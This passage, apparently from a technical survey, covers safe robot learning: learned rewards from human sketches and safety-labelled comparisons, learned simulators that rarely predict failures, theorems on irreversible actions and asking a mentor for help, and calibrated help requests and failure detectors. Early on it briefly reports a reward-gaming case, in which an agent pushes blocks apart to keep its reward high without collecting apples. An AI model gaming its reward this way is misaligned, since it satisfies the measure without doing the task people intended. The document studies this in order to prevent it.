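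The learned reward still needed some programming. Since the sketches measured closeness to an apple, the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward dropped suddenly from a high value, a sign that the agent had eaten the apple.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined an ordinary agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and collected almost no apples. ReQueST's agent got its reward from the sketches, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and it was the only one that could do the task. It sometimes bumped into the blocks, mostly in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

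### DROPJ: playing inside the simulator

ReQueST's search for clips is slow. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* measured more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip in a car-racing game. The person had to wait about four hours for the 75 clips used for the best ReQueST model. The paper also describes MoP-RL, a variant in which people compare clips instead of labelling them. MoP-RL generates the clips by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, which adds even more computation.

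The paper's own method, DROPJ, leaves the search to a person, who plays the racing game inside the learned simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds and sometimes drives badly on purpose. DROPJ then shows pairs of short clips from these drives and asks whether each one is safe. Only if both are safe does it ask which is better. The answers determine a label $\mu$:

| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | Label $\mu$ |
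|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |

The reward model predicts a probability $P$ that the person prefers the first clip, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises

$$-\mu\log P-(1-\mu)\log(1-P).$$

This loss is smallest when $P=\mu$. With a label of 0.75, training stops widening the gap between the two clips' rewards once it reaches $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's reward down. But because the result is still a single reward, enough progress along the track could outweigh a little driving on the grass. Two unsafe clips also count as equally bad, so a robot trained this way would get no direct evidence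 that grazing a hand is better than stabbing it.

After 500 comparisons, which took about an hour, the car slowed for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons. Asking about safety added only about half a second per question. The car also covered significantly less track than one trained on comparisons that allowed ties, a trade-off that makes sense in a city centre but not in a race.

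A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and let people name the hazard that decided their answer. Lowering the weight of one hazard made the car more careful about the others. With a weight of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes, and swapping the weights had the opposite effect. But lowering the weight for hitting other cars also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions knocked it into them.

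The reasons also made the reward model less sensitive to some mistakes. When the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ's car still stayed almost entirely off the grass. Mistakes about unsafe clips did far more damage, and the method failed once more than 15% of those answers were wrong. Careful people can make fewer mistakes than that, at least in this game. When a second person answered the same questions, the two disagreed on only 2% of the pairs that both had answered and that included an unsafe clip. But both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the learned simulator had produced images that made no sense.

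### Can a simulator built from safe data show an accident?

If people explore safely, the learned simulator trains on recordings without accidents, but people must later recognise danger in the clips it produces. To test whether this works, Rahtz and colleagues removed every exploration trajectory that contained an unsafe state, trained a new learned simulator on the rest, collected new sketches of its clips and retrained the reward models. The resulting agents were not significantly less safe.

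This result is encouraging but limited, because the simulator never had to predict a fall. The contractors gave negative scores for being *near* the edge, and safe recordings contain plenty of views from there. Some accidents happen without such a warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises to porcelain.

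DROPJ states that the recordings should include past failures or staged ones, such as a car stopping gently against a foam barrier. Its own 600 recorded drives included some deliberate mistakes. The agent did nothing unsafe during training, but the method still relied on unsafe driving.

Robot-arm simulators trained mostly on successes tend to predict success. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted a learned simulator to a real arm using only successful attempts at moving a cup. They then gave it the actions from 71 real failures. In 65 cases, an automatic image comparison found the predicted outcome closer to a success than to a failure. A person judging these predicted clips would often have approved of actions that drop the real cup.

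*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in five pretrained simulators. When a grasp goes wrong, the object may tip, slide or slip out of the gripper, but the simulators tended to leave it near its starting position. The best simulator predicted object movement only 10% more accurately than a still picture of the first frame, and two were less accurate than the picture.

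*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. Its simulator, Prophet, was fine-tuned only on successes but still produced realistic failures, including an arm that stops short of its target. These are selected examples, not a failure count. Stopping short may also be one of the easier failures to predict, because the object doesn't move.

#### Adding failures to the training data

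Xu and colleagues improved their simulator by adding failures to its training data. They took successful recordings, kept the beginning and changed the later actions, such as by tilting the wrist or opening the gripper too early. Then they ran the altered actions on the real arm and recorded what happened, so the simulator could learn how different actions from the same starting point lead to different outcomes. In two tests with 15 failures each, the simulator still predicted success-like outcomes for 10 of the 30 failures, compared with 27 after the same amount of extra training on successes alone.

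Human judgements confirmed the improvement. Three people who didn't know which simulator had made each clip judged the predictions for 15 failures. By majority vote, 8 of the clips made before the repair looked like successes, and none of those made afterwards did.

But the repair for the cup did not carry over to picking up a cube. In one set of simulated tasks, a similar repair also made the model misclassify more successes as failures (38%, up from 31%). Collecting the training data also required the arm to fail 90 times, which would be too dangerous with a knife near a guest's face.

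Physics simulators can provide some of the missing failures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues varied the position, angle or timing of simulated grasps and recorded about 62,000 trajectories, more than 13,000 of which involved failures. Training on this data, with extra emphasis on the objects and points of contact, reduced one learned simulator's error in predicting object movement by 28%, and by 35% for objects absent from the new training data. Its predictions on videos of real failures also improved slightly. Its error was still about 70% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

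In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided recording the failures by altering the actions in successful recordings and having their simulator generate several possible outcomes. Automatic judges scored each outcome for following the actions and for obeying physics. Both scores were necessary. With the physics score alone, the simulator tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, since a still scene breaks no physical laws. This is safe, but it replaces evidence about real accidents with another model's estimate of what looks plausible.

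### Training VLAs on simulated experience

Learned simulators are already accurate enough to improve vision-language-action models (VLAs) that then run on physical robots. *Ctrl-World* (2025) used simulated rollouts to teach a policy to follow new instructions. *WoVR+* (2026) trained one policy for six tasks, three with one arm and three with two. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a learned simulator on four tasks, including finding the right position for a cup and pushing a T-shaped block.

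| Work | Real-robot test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ctrl-World* | New instructions | 38.7% | 83.4% |
| *WoVR+* | Six tasks | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | Four tasks | 43.4% | 75.1% |

These percentages measure task success, not damage. The real robot also has to practise. *WoVR+* started with 100 demonstrations and 120 real rollouts per task, or 720 rollouts in all, which would take XDOF's workstations a day and a half. After that, the policy improved without any more data from the robot. *Ctrl-World* reports that its simulator can fail when a task requires precise contact, and that it is probably not accurate enough to improve a robot's basic skill on familiar instructions.

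An inaccurate simulator can also make a policy worse. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared Ctrl-World, trained on expert data, with WorldSync, a simulator designed to follow the robot's actions more closely. On four real tasks, policies trained with WorldSync had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than those trained with Ctrl-World. On two of the tasks, training with Ctrl-World brought no improvement or lowered the success rate. Each result comes from 25 trials, so a 12-point difference is only three successes, but the policies trained with WorldSync did better on all four tasks.

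Simulated and real practice can also run side by side. *WorldSample* (2026) uses a learned simulator to get more training from each real rollout. It averaged 82% success on five real tasks, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, and on two of them it reached 95% with a third to a half fewer real steps. Human demonstrations were the safest data to collect, but fine-tuning the simulator on them alone helped only a little in predicting what an imperfect robot would do. The robot's own practice data, which included failures and recoveries, helped more.

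### Does a simulated test predict a real one?

Developers can also use a learned simulator to test a finished policy. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, explains two common measures of how well such tests agree with reality. One, the Pearson correlation, is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if the rates are not equal. For example, if three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality and the simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is 1.

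The other measure, mean maximum rank violation, looks at pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order. For $n$ policies with real success rates $R_i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\,m_{ij},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator orders policies $i$ and $j$ wrongly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real rates are 80%, 60% and 55%, and the simulator swaps the last two policies. The violations are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so the average is about 0.03. A low value means that the simulator confuses only policies of similar quality.

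Choromanski and colleagues turned Google's video generator Veo into a robot simulator and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on a two-armed robot. It ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks, and predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated. When the researchers changed the background, added toys as distractions or introduced new objects, it predicted which changes would reduce one policy's performance most, with a correlation of 0.86 and a rank violation of 0.06. Its predicted success rates were too low, which doesn't matter for choosing the better of two policies but does matter for deciding whether either is reliable enough to work near people.

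Tu and colleagues report even closer agreement. They ran each of six policies from the same 90 starting scenes, for a total of 540 simulated rollouts, and used GPT-5 to judge the videos. The simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and a rank violation of 0.002.

Neither measure shows whether a simulator predicts rare accidents. A few hundred real trials will often contain no injuries, and a simulator that never predicted injuries would then match the real results perfectly.

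Testers are more likely to find unsafe behavior if they start from dangerous scenes. Choromanski and colleagues used AI models to devise scenes with a hazard that the robot could avoid only by considering both the image and the instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. It also closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. The researchers then recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

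This is good evidence that the dangers the simulator found were real, but it doesn't show how many the simulator missed. Each simulated rollout lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. A developer could estimate the miss rate by also testing the real robot on a sample of the scenes that looked safe in simulation, with a dummy hand in place of a guest's.

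## Irreversible actions and asking for help

Even a thoroughly tested robot will eventually meet a situation that wasn't in any simulation. Often it can try something, see that it was wrong and correct it. But after an *irreversible action*, such as dropping a glass or burning a guest, it can't return to its earlier situation. A robot that doesn't know which of its untried actions are irreversible may have to ask someone who does.

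### Why most guarantees assume that mistakes can be made up for

Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much less total reward it earns than a reference such as the best possible policy. Typical guarantees say that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If regret equals the square root of the number of steps, the learner loses 100 points in 10,000 steps and 1,000 points in a million, so its average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Such a learner can try everything early on, because the early losses become negligible when averaged over a long run of good decisions.

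Trial and error works only if no single mistake does too much harm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe several ways theorists build in that assumption. Some reset the learner to its starting point after each attempt. Others assume that it can always get from any state to any other. A third group judges each action only against what is possible from the learner's current state, ignoring how it got there. By that measure, a robot that has broken every glass in the house gets a perfect score for serving drinks from then on, because no policy could do better without glasses.

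*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that permanently lowers the reward a learner can earn. Standard algorithms explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner has two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and neither can be undone. Nothing the learner has seen shows which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

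No algorithm can guarantee low regret when its first move may be an irreversible trap. The learner could be in a world where action A is good and action B is the trap, or in one where they are swapped. If it first picks A with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-p)(T-1)$ in the first world and $p(T-1)$ in the second. The larger of these is at least $(T-1)/2$. Over a million steps, the best strategy for the worst case is to toss a coin, which loses about 500,000 points on average. Refusing to explore doesn't help, because the learner must still make a first move, and that may be the trap.

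The learner therefore needs outside support. A simulator provides resets, and a safety filter contains prior knowledge of what is dangerous. The remaining option is a *mentor*, a person who shows the right action when the learner asks. Unlike in a takeover, where the person decides when to step in, the learner has to recognise when it needs help.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score a learner by its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm:

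$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the chance that the action in round $t$ causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The product of these chances can be close to zero even when their average is close to one. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds acts correctly 99.9% of the time, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

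The 2024 paper proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help at a rate that never fades to zero or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The proof constructs a world like one where a single number between 0 and 1, such as how full a cup is, describes each situation. This range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two grips carries no risk, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle. Knowing which grip is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next.

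Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 times learns the safe grip in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in about 90% of rounds, and half of its guesses are wrong, so it makes 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the learner with about a 0.001% chance of avoiding irreversible harm, which the mentor would certainly avoid.

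### When asking can fade

In that world the mentor's choices follow no pattern, so the learner can't generalise from them. Plaut and colleagues show that the learner can ask for help less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, which can mean either of two things. The first is that the class has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which it contains a policy for every combination of answers. Rules of the form "Hand over the cup only if it is less than $x$ full" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule hands over the fuller of two cups but not the emptier. This condition also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a small part of the range. The second, a finite *Littlestone dimension*, restricts the class more but allows an adversary to choose every situation.

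Both conditions also need an assumption called *local generalisation*. If the mentor showed action $\pi^m(s')$ in situation $s'$, using it in a similar situation $s$ can't be much riskier than the mentor's own choice there:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Suppose $L$ is 0.001 per centimetre, and the mentor has shown how to pass a knife to a guest 60 centimetres away. Copying that action when the guest is 58 centimetres away changes the risk by at most 0.002.

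The assumption looks doubtful for robots, because small changes in contact can change the risk abruptly. A glass standing at the edge of a table can fall if it is moved a millimetre further out. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection about medical images by saying that a suitable description of the situation would put two such cases far apart. The learner doesn't need to know this description or the value of $L$, but it must be able to measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones under that description.

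### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot can avoid most catastrophes by never moving, so the 2025 paper also requires high reward. The world has infinitely many states and no resets, and the learner starts with no prior knowledge of it. Regret now means how much less reward the learner earns than the mentor would from the same starting state. The proof builds the learner in three steps, which the paper calls reductions. To see the sizes involved, suppose there are a million time steps, each situation is described by one number, $L=1$, and the class of policies is so simple that a learner shown every answer would make only one mistake.

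1. **From every answer to some answers.** The learner asks at random in about one step in 32, or 32,000 times in all, and learns only from those answers. It may now make about 32 mistakes instead of one.
2. **From few mistakes to little risk.** The learner also asks whenever no earlier answer recommending the action it has in mind came from a situation within a distance of 0.001. By local generalisation, each remaining mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so all 32 together add at most 0.032.
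3. **From little risk to high reward.** Regret has two parts. The learner may be in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and it may take worse actions in the states where it is:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{worse states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{worse actions}}.$$

Here $s_t^m$ is the state the mentor would have reached. The learner loses at most 32 points from the worse actions, one per mistake. A learner that reaches a bad state may lose a point at every step from then on, so it loses at most the risk from the second step multiplied by a million steps, or about 32,000 points, from the worse states.

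### What the guarantee is worth

The final theorem confirms this pattern. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, both the regret and the number of queries grow at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from constants and a logarithm. The exponent is below 1 for every $n$, so the average regret and the rate of asking both approach zero. How soon they do so depends heavily on $n$:

| Numbers describing the situation | Bound after a million steps | Steps until the bound falls to 10% of $T$ | Time at 50 steps per second |
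|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million | 6 hours |
| 6 | 370,000 | 100 trillion | 63,000 years |

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of one rigid object, such as a plate. Ten objects require 60 numbers, which raises the bound after a million steps to about 890,000.

The omitted factors make the regret bound even larger. Under the VC condition, it also contains the VC dimension times $\log T$, and $\log T$ is about 14 for a million steps. With six numbers, the bound then exceeds a million, the most that any learner could lose, unless the constants are small. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes the whole state, knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare the last requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built, and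 say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

These are upper bounds for the worst case, and a real robot might do far better. It would also normally start with demonstrations, which the theorem doesn't account for and which the researchers expect would improve the bounds considerably. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that learning without resets isn't hopeless when some errors are irreversible, but it can't be used to certify a kitchen robot.

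### Short lists of hypotheses and pessimistic agents

Kosoy had earlier obtained a regret bound for a world with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses about how the world and the mentor behave. The learner drops hypotheses as they become improbable, and acts alone only if the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Suppose the learner plans to slide a plate across the table, but under one remaining hypothesis the mentor never slides plates. The learner then lets the mentor decide, and the mentor's action is evidence about that hypothesis.

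This theorem assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and has some chance of choosing the best action in every state. Under these conditions, the learner approaches the best possible reward, even if the mentor often chooses badly. The learner also asks for help much less often. Over a million steps, regret grows to about 32,000 and the number of requests to only about 32, before multiplying by other factors. One of these is the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses would make both figures at least 1,000 times larger.

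*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more general worlds, where the next event may depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner assigns a probability to each possible world-model in a list. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

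For example, suppose a robot can carry a glass by a shortcut or a careful route, and considers three models:

| Model | Belief | Value of shortcut | Value of careful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The floor is damp | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The floor is icy | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

With $\beta=0.8$, the robot only has to consider the first two models. The shortcut's worst-case value across them is 0.8, so the robot takes it. With $\beta=0.95$, the robot must also consider the third model, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to 0. The careful route's worst case is 0.6, so the robot takes that route instead.

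A learner this cautious would rarely discover anything new, so it sometimes asks the mentor. It asks when, under a plausible guess about the mentor and the world, the mentor could do clearly better, or when its own worst-case reward is zero whatever it does. Eventually its policy is at least as good as the mentor's, and the chance that it asks approaches zero.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the learner probably never causes a given kind of event that hasn't already happened. Nobody has to describe the event beforehand. For any event that isn't too complex to compute, the learner's list contains a copy of the true world, except that in the copy all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Experience can't count against this copy until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner keeps taking it into account. If the learner's initial belief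 in the copy is 0.001, $\beta=0.99999$ keeps the chance of failure below 1%.

The theorem protects only against events that have never happened before. Once a mentor has broken a glass, it no longer covers broken glasses. The same caution can also keep the robot from trying harmless new ways of working, since those are unprecedented too. The results on reward and asking for help hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter say the computation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

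They do give a reason for any robot with a supervisor to ask the supervisor to act instead of asking for approval. A person may always avoid disasters when acting themselves, yet fail to recognise that a robot's unfamiliar sequence of actions leads to one.

### Calibrated requests for help

Practical systems replace the theorist's distance measure with an estimate of the robot's own uncertainty. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced an influential early version called KnowNo. A person says "place the bowl in the microwave", and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

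1. A language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives a confidence for each option.
3. The system keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that doesn't require accurate confidences. People label the correct option in, say, 400 practice scenarios. For a target of 85%, the basic method ranks the model's confidences in the correct options from highest to lowest and takes the 341st as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks for help. If the language model is overconfident, the threshold is lower and the robot asks more questions,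 so the target still holds.

In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials and chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% without help. The robot completed the task in only 76% of trials. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step and that the person answers correctly, so it doesn't cover a slipping grip. It also counts all errors equally toward the permitted 15%, whether the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave or throws an apple into the wrong bin.

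Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) cover the movements as well in a recent successor, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They train a small network to predict how far a VLA's next action will be from an expert's. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the action. They choose the threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures, so the guarantee applies to whole tasks rather than single choices. In simulation, success rates rose by an average of 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points, depending on the VLA.

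Calibrating the threshold takes many runs. Suppose a developer allows a 10% failure rate, tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, and accepts a 10% chance of approving a threshold that exceeds that rate. A threshold then passes only if at most 3 of its 100 tasks fail. The 1,000 runs would occupy XDOF's workstations for about two days. Someone has to restore the scene before each run, and the more permissive thresholds will produce failures. The method therefore has to be calibrated where scenes can be reset and failures do little harm, even when the robot it is meant to protect works under neither condition. For tasks with a knife, developers would have to calibrate it in a simulator and hope that the threshold also works on the real robot.

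### Noticing that something is going wrong

Other systems watch for signs of failure during an attempt. *SAFE* (2025) uses a VLA's internal activity to estimate whether the attempt will fail, and an alarm either stops the robot or hands control to a person. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the VLA's uncertainty about each piece of its output, and worked best when people had labelled the exact moments when the robot needed help. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that detects dangerous, erratic movement with one that can warn before the movement becomes erratic.

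Timing matters as much as accuracy, because an alarm can't prevent a drop once the glass has left the gripper. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore tries to identify when a failure begins. Like SAFE, it sets the alarm threshold using recordings of normal attempts.

That creates a difficulty, because a robot most needs the alarm when conditions are *not* normal. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested detectors on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. Their own method also trains and calibrates the detector on attempts with altered scenes and reworded instructions. The table gives F1 scores for two VLAs, averaged over nine alarm settings:

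| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Sound the alarm on every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies, but with π0 neither detector matched the F1 score of an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm scores misleadingly well on F1 when most attempts fail, and one well-chosen setting might beat the average of nine settings. Both detectors are still far from the perfect one that the theorem assumes.

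An agent can also notice a mistake and still fail to recover from it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents that noticed their first mistake did no better afterwards than those that didn't, with the two groups' results within two percentage points of each other. In that study, 75% of the recorded unsafe actions were irreversible.

### Learning what can be undone

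A robot that knew which actions it could undo would need to ask only about the others. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns this from the order of events in recordings. If a whole glass always comes before a broken one and never after it, the robot can infer that breaking is irreversible. The method has no regret guarantee, and it depends on the recordings. If they show people laying tables but never clearing them, taking a plate out of the cupboard also looks irreversible. The robot learns nothing about breakage if no glass ever breaks in the recordings.

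In *reset-free learning*, the robot also practises undoing its own work. Fang and colleagues' robot learned this way on reversible pairs of tasks. When it got stuck, such as by pushing an object out of reach, the problem took someone a minute to fix. But this approach can't teach a robot to undo a spill of hot oil.

A *side-effect penalty* discourages unnecessary changes instead of predicting which ones are harmful. Amodei and colleagues discussed comparing the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had stayed passive:

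$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,d\big(s_t,\,s_t^{\text{passive}}\big).$$

The term $d$ measures the difference, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $d$ counts the objects that have changed, laying ten forks incurs ten times the penalty of breaking one glass. A better measure would give a small penalty for moving a fork that can go back in the drawer and a large one for breaking the glass. The passive comparison also penalizes a robot for catching a falling glass, because the catch changes the outcome.

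### Does help arrive in time?

In all the theorems above, the mentor supplies an action in the same step in which the learner asks, so the environment doesn't change before the answer arrives. The same is true for a text assistant, but a robot moving at half a metre per second travels two metres if a person takes four seconds to answer.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that a learner may have to stay safe by itself until help comes. They study a learner that has no mentor and can either follow its existing policy or *abstain*, which always earns zero. Suppose the policy earns 0.5 in a familiar situation, and its reward falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance from that situation. At a distance of 0.2, it still earns at least 0.1. At a distance of 10, it could earn as little as −19.5, so the learner should abstain. Their algorithm explores only within a trusted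 region around the familiar situation, and its average regret approaches zero if situations keep coming from the same distribution. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this result, and the best choice is always to abstain.

Abstaining is harmless by assumption in this model, but a robot that is already carrying a hot pan may have no harmless way to stop. It would therefore have to ask for help while it can still reach a place where waiting is safe, and wait there for as long as an answer might take.

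In practice, the robot should check a whole movement before starting it. Suppose carrying a pan from the stove takes 30 decisions, and each has an independent 1% chance of being unfamiliar. The robot then has a 26% chance of needing help at some point along the way. If it predicts all 30 situations before lifting the pan, it can ask about the doubtful ones then, though this delays dinner.

Someone also has to be free to answer. If one person supports 100 robots, and each asks for help twice an hour for 30 seconds, the requests take 100 minutes of work per hour, so the queue keeps growing. A robot that stopped somewhere safe for a ten-second wait may be there for an hour. Liaw and Plaut also doubt that every deployed system can have its own human supervisor.

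If a child runs into the kitchen after the robot has lifted the pan, prediction doesn't help, and the robot has to act before anyone can answer a question. It has to use a safety filter or recovery policy that its developers prepared in advance. Once the pan is back on the stove, the robot can ask what to do next.
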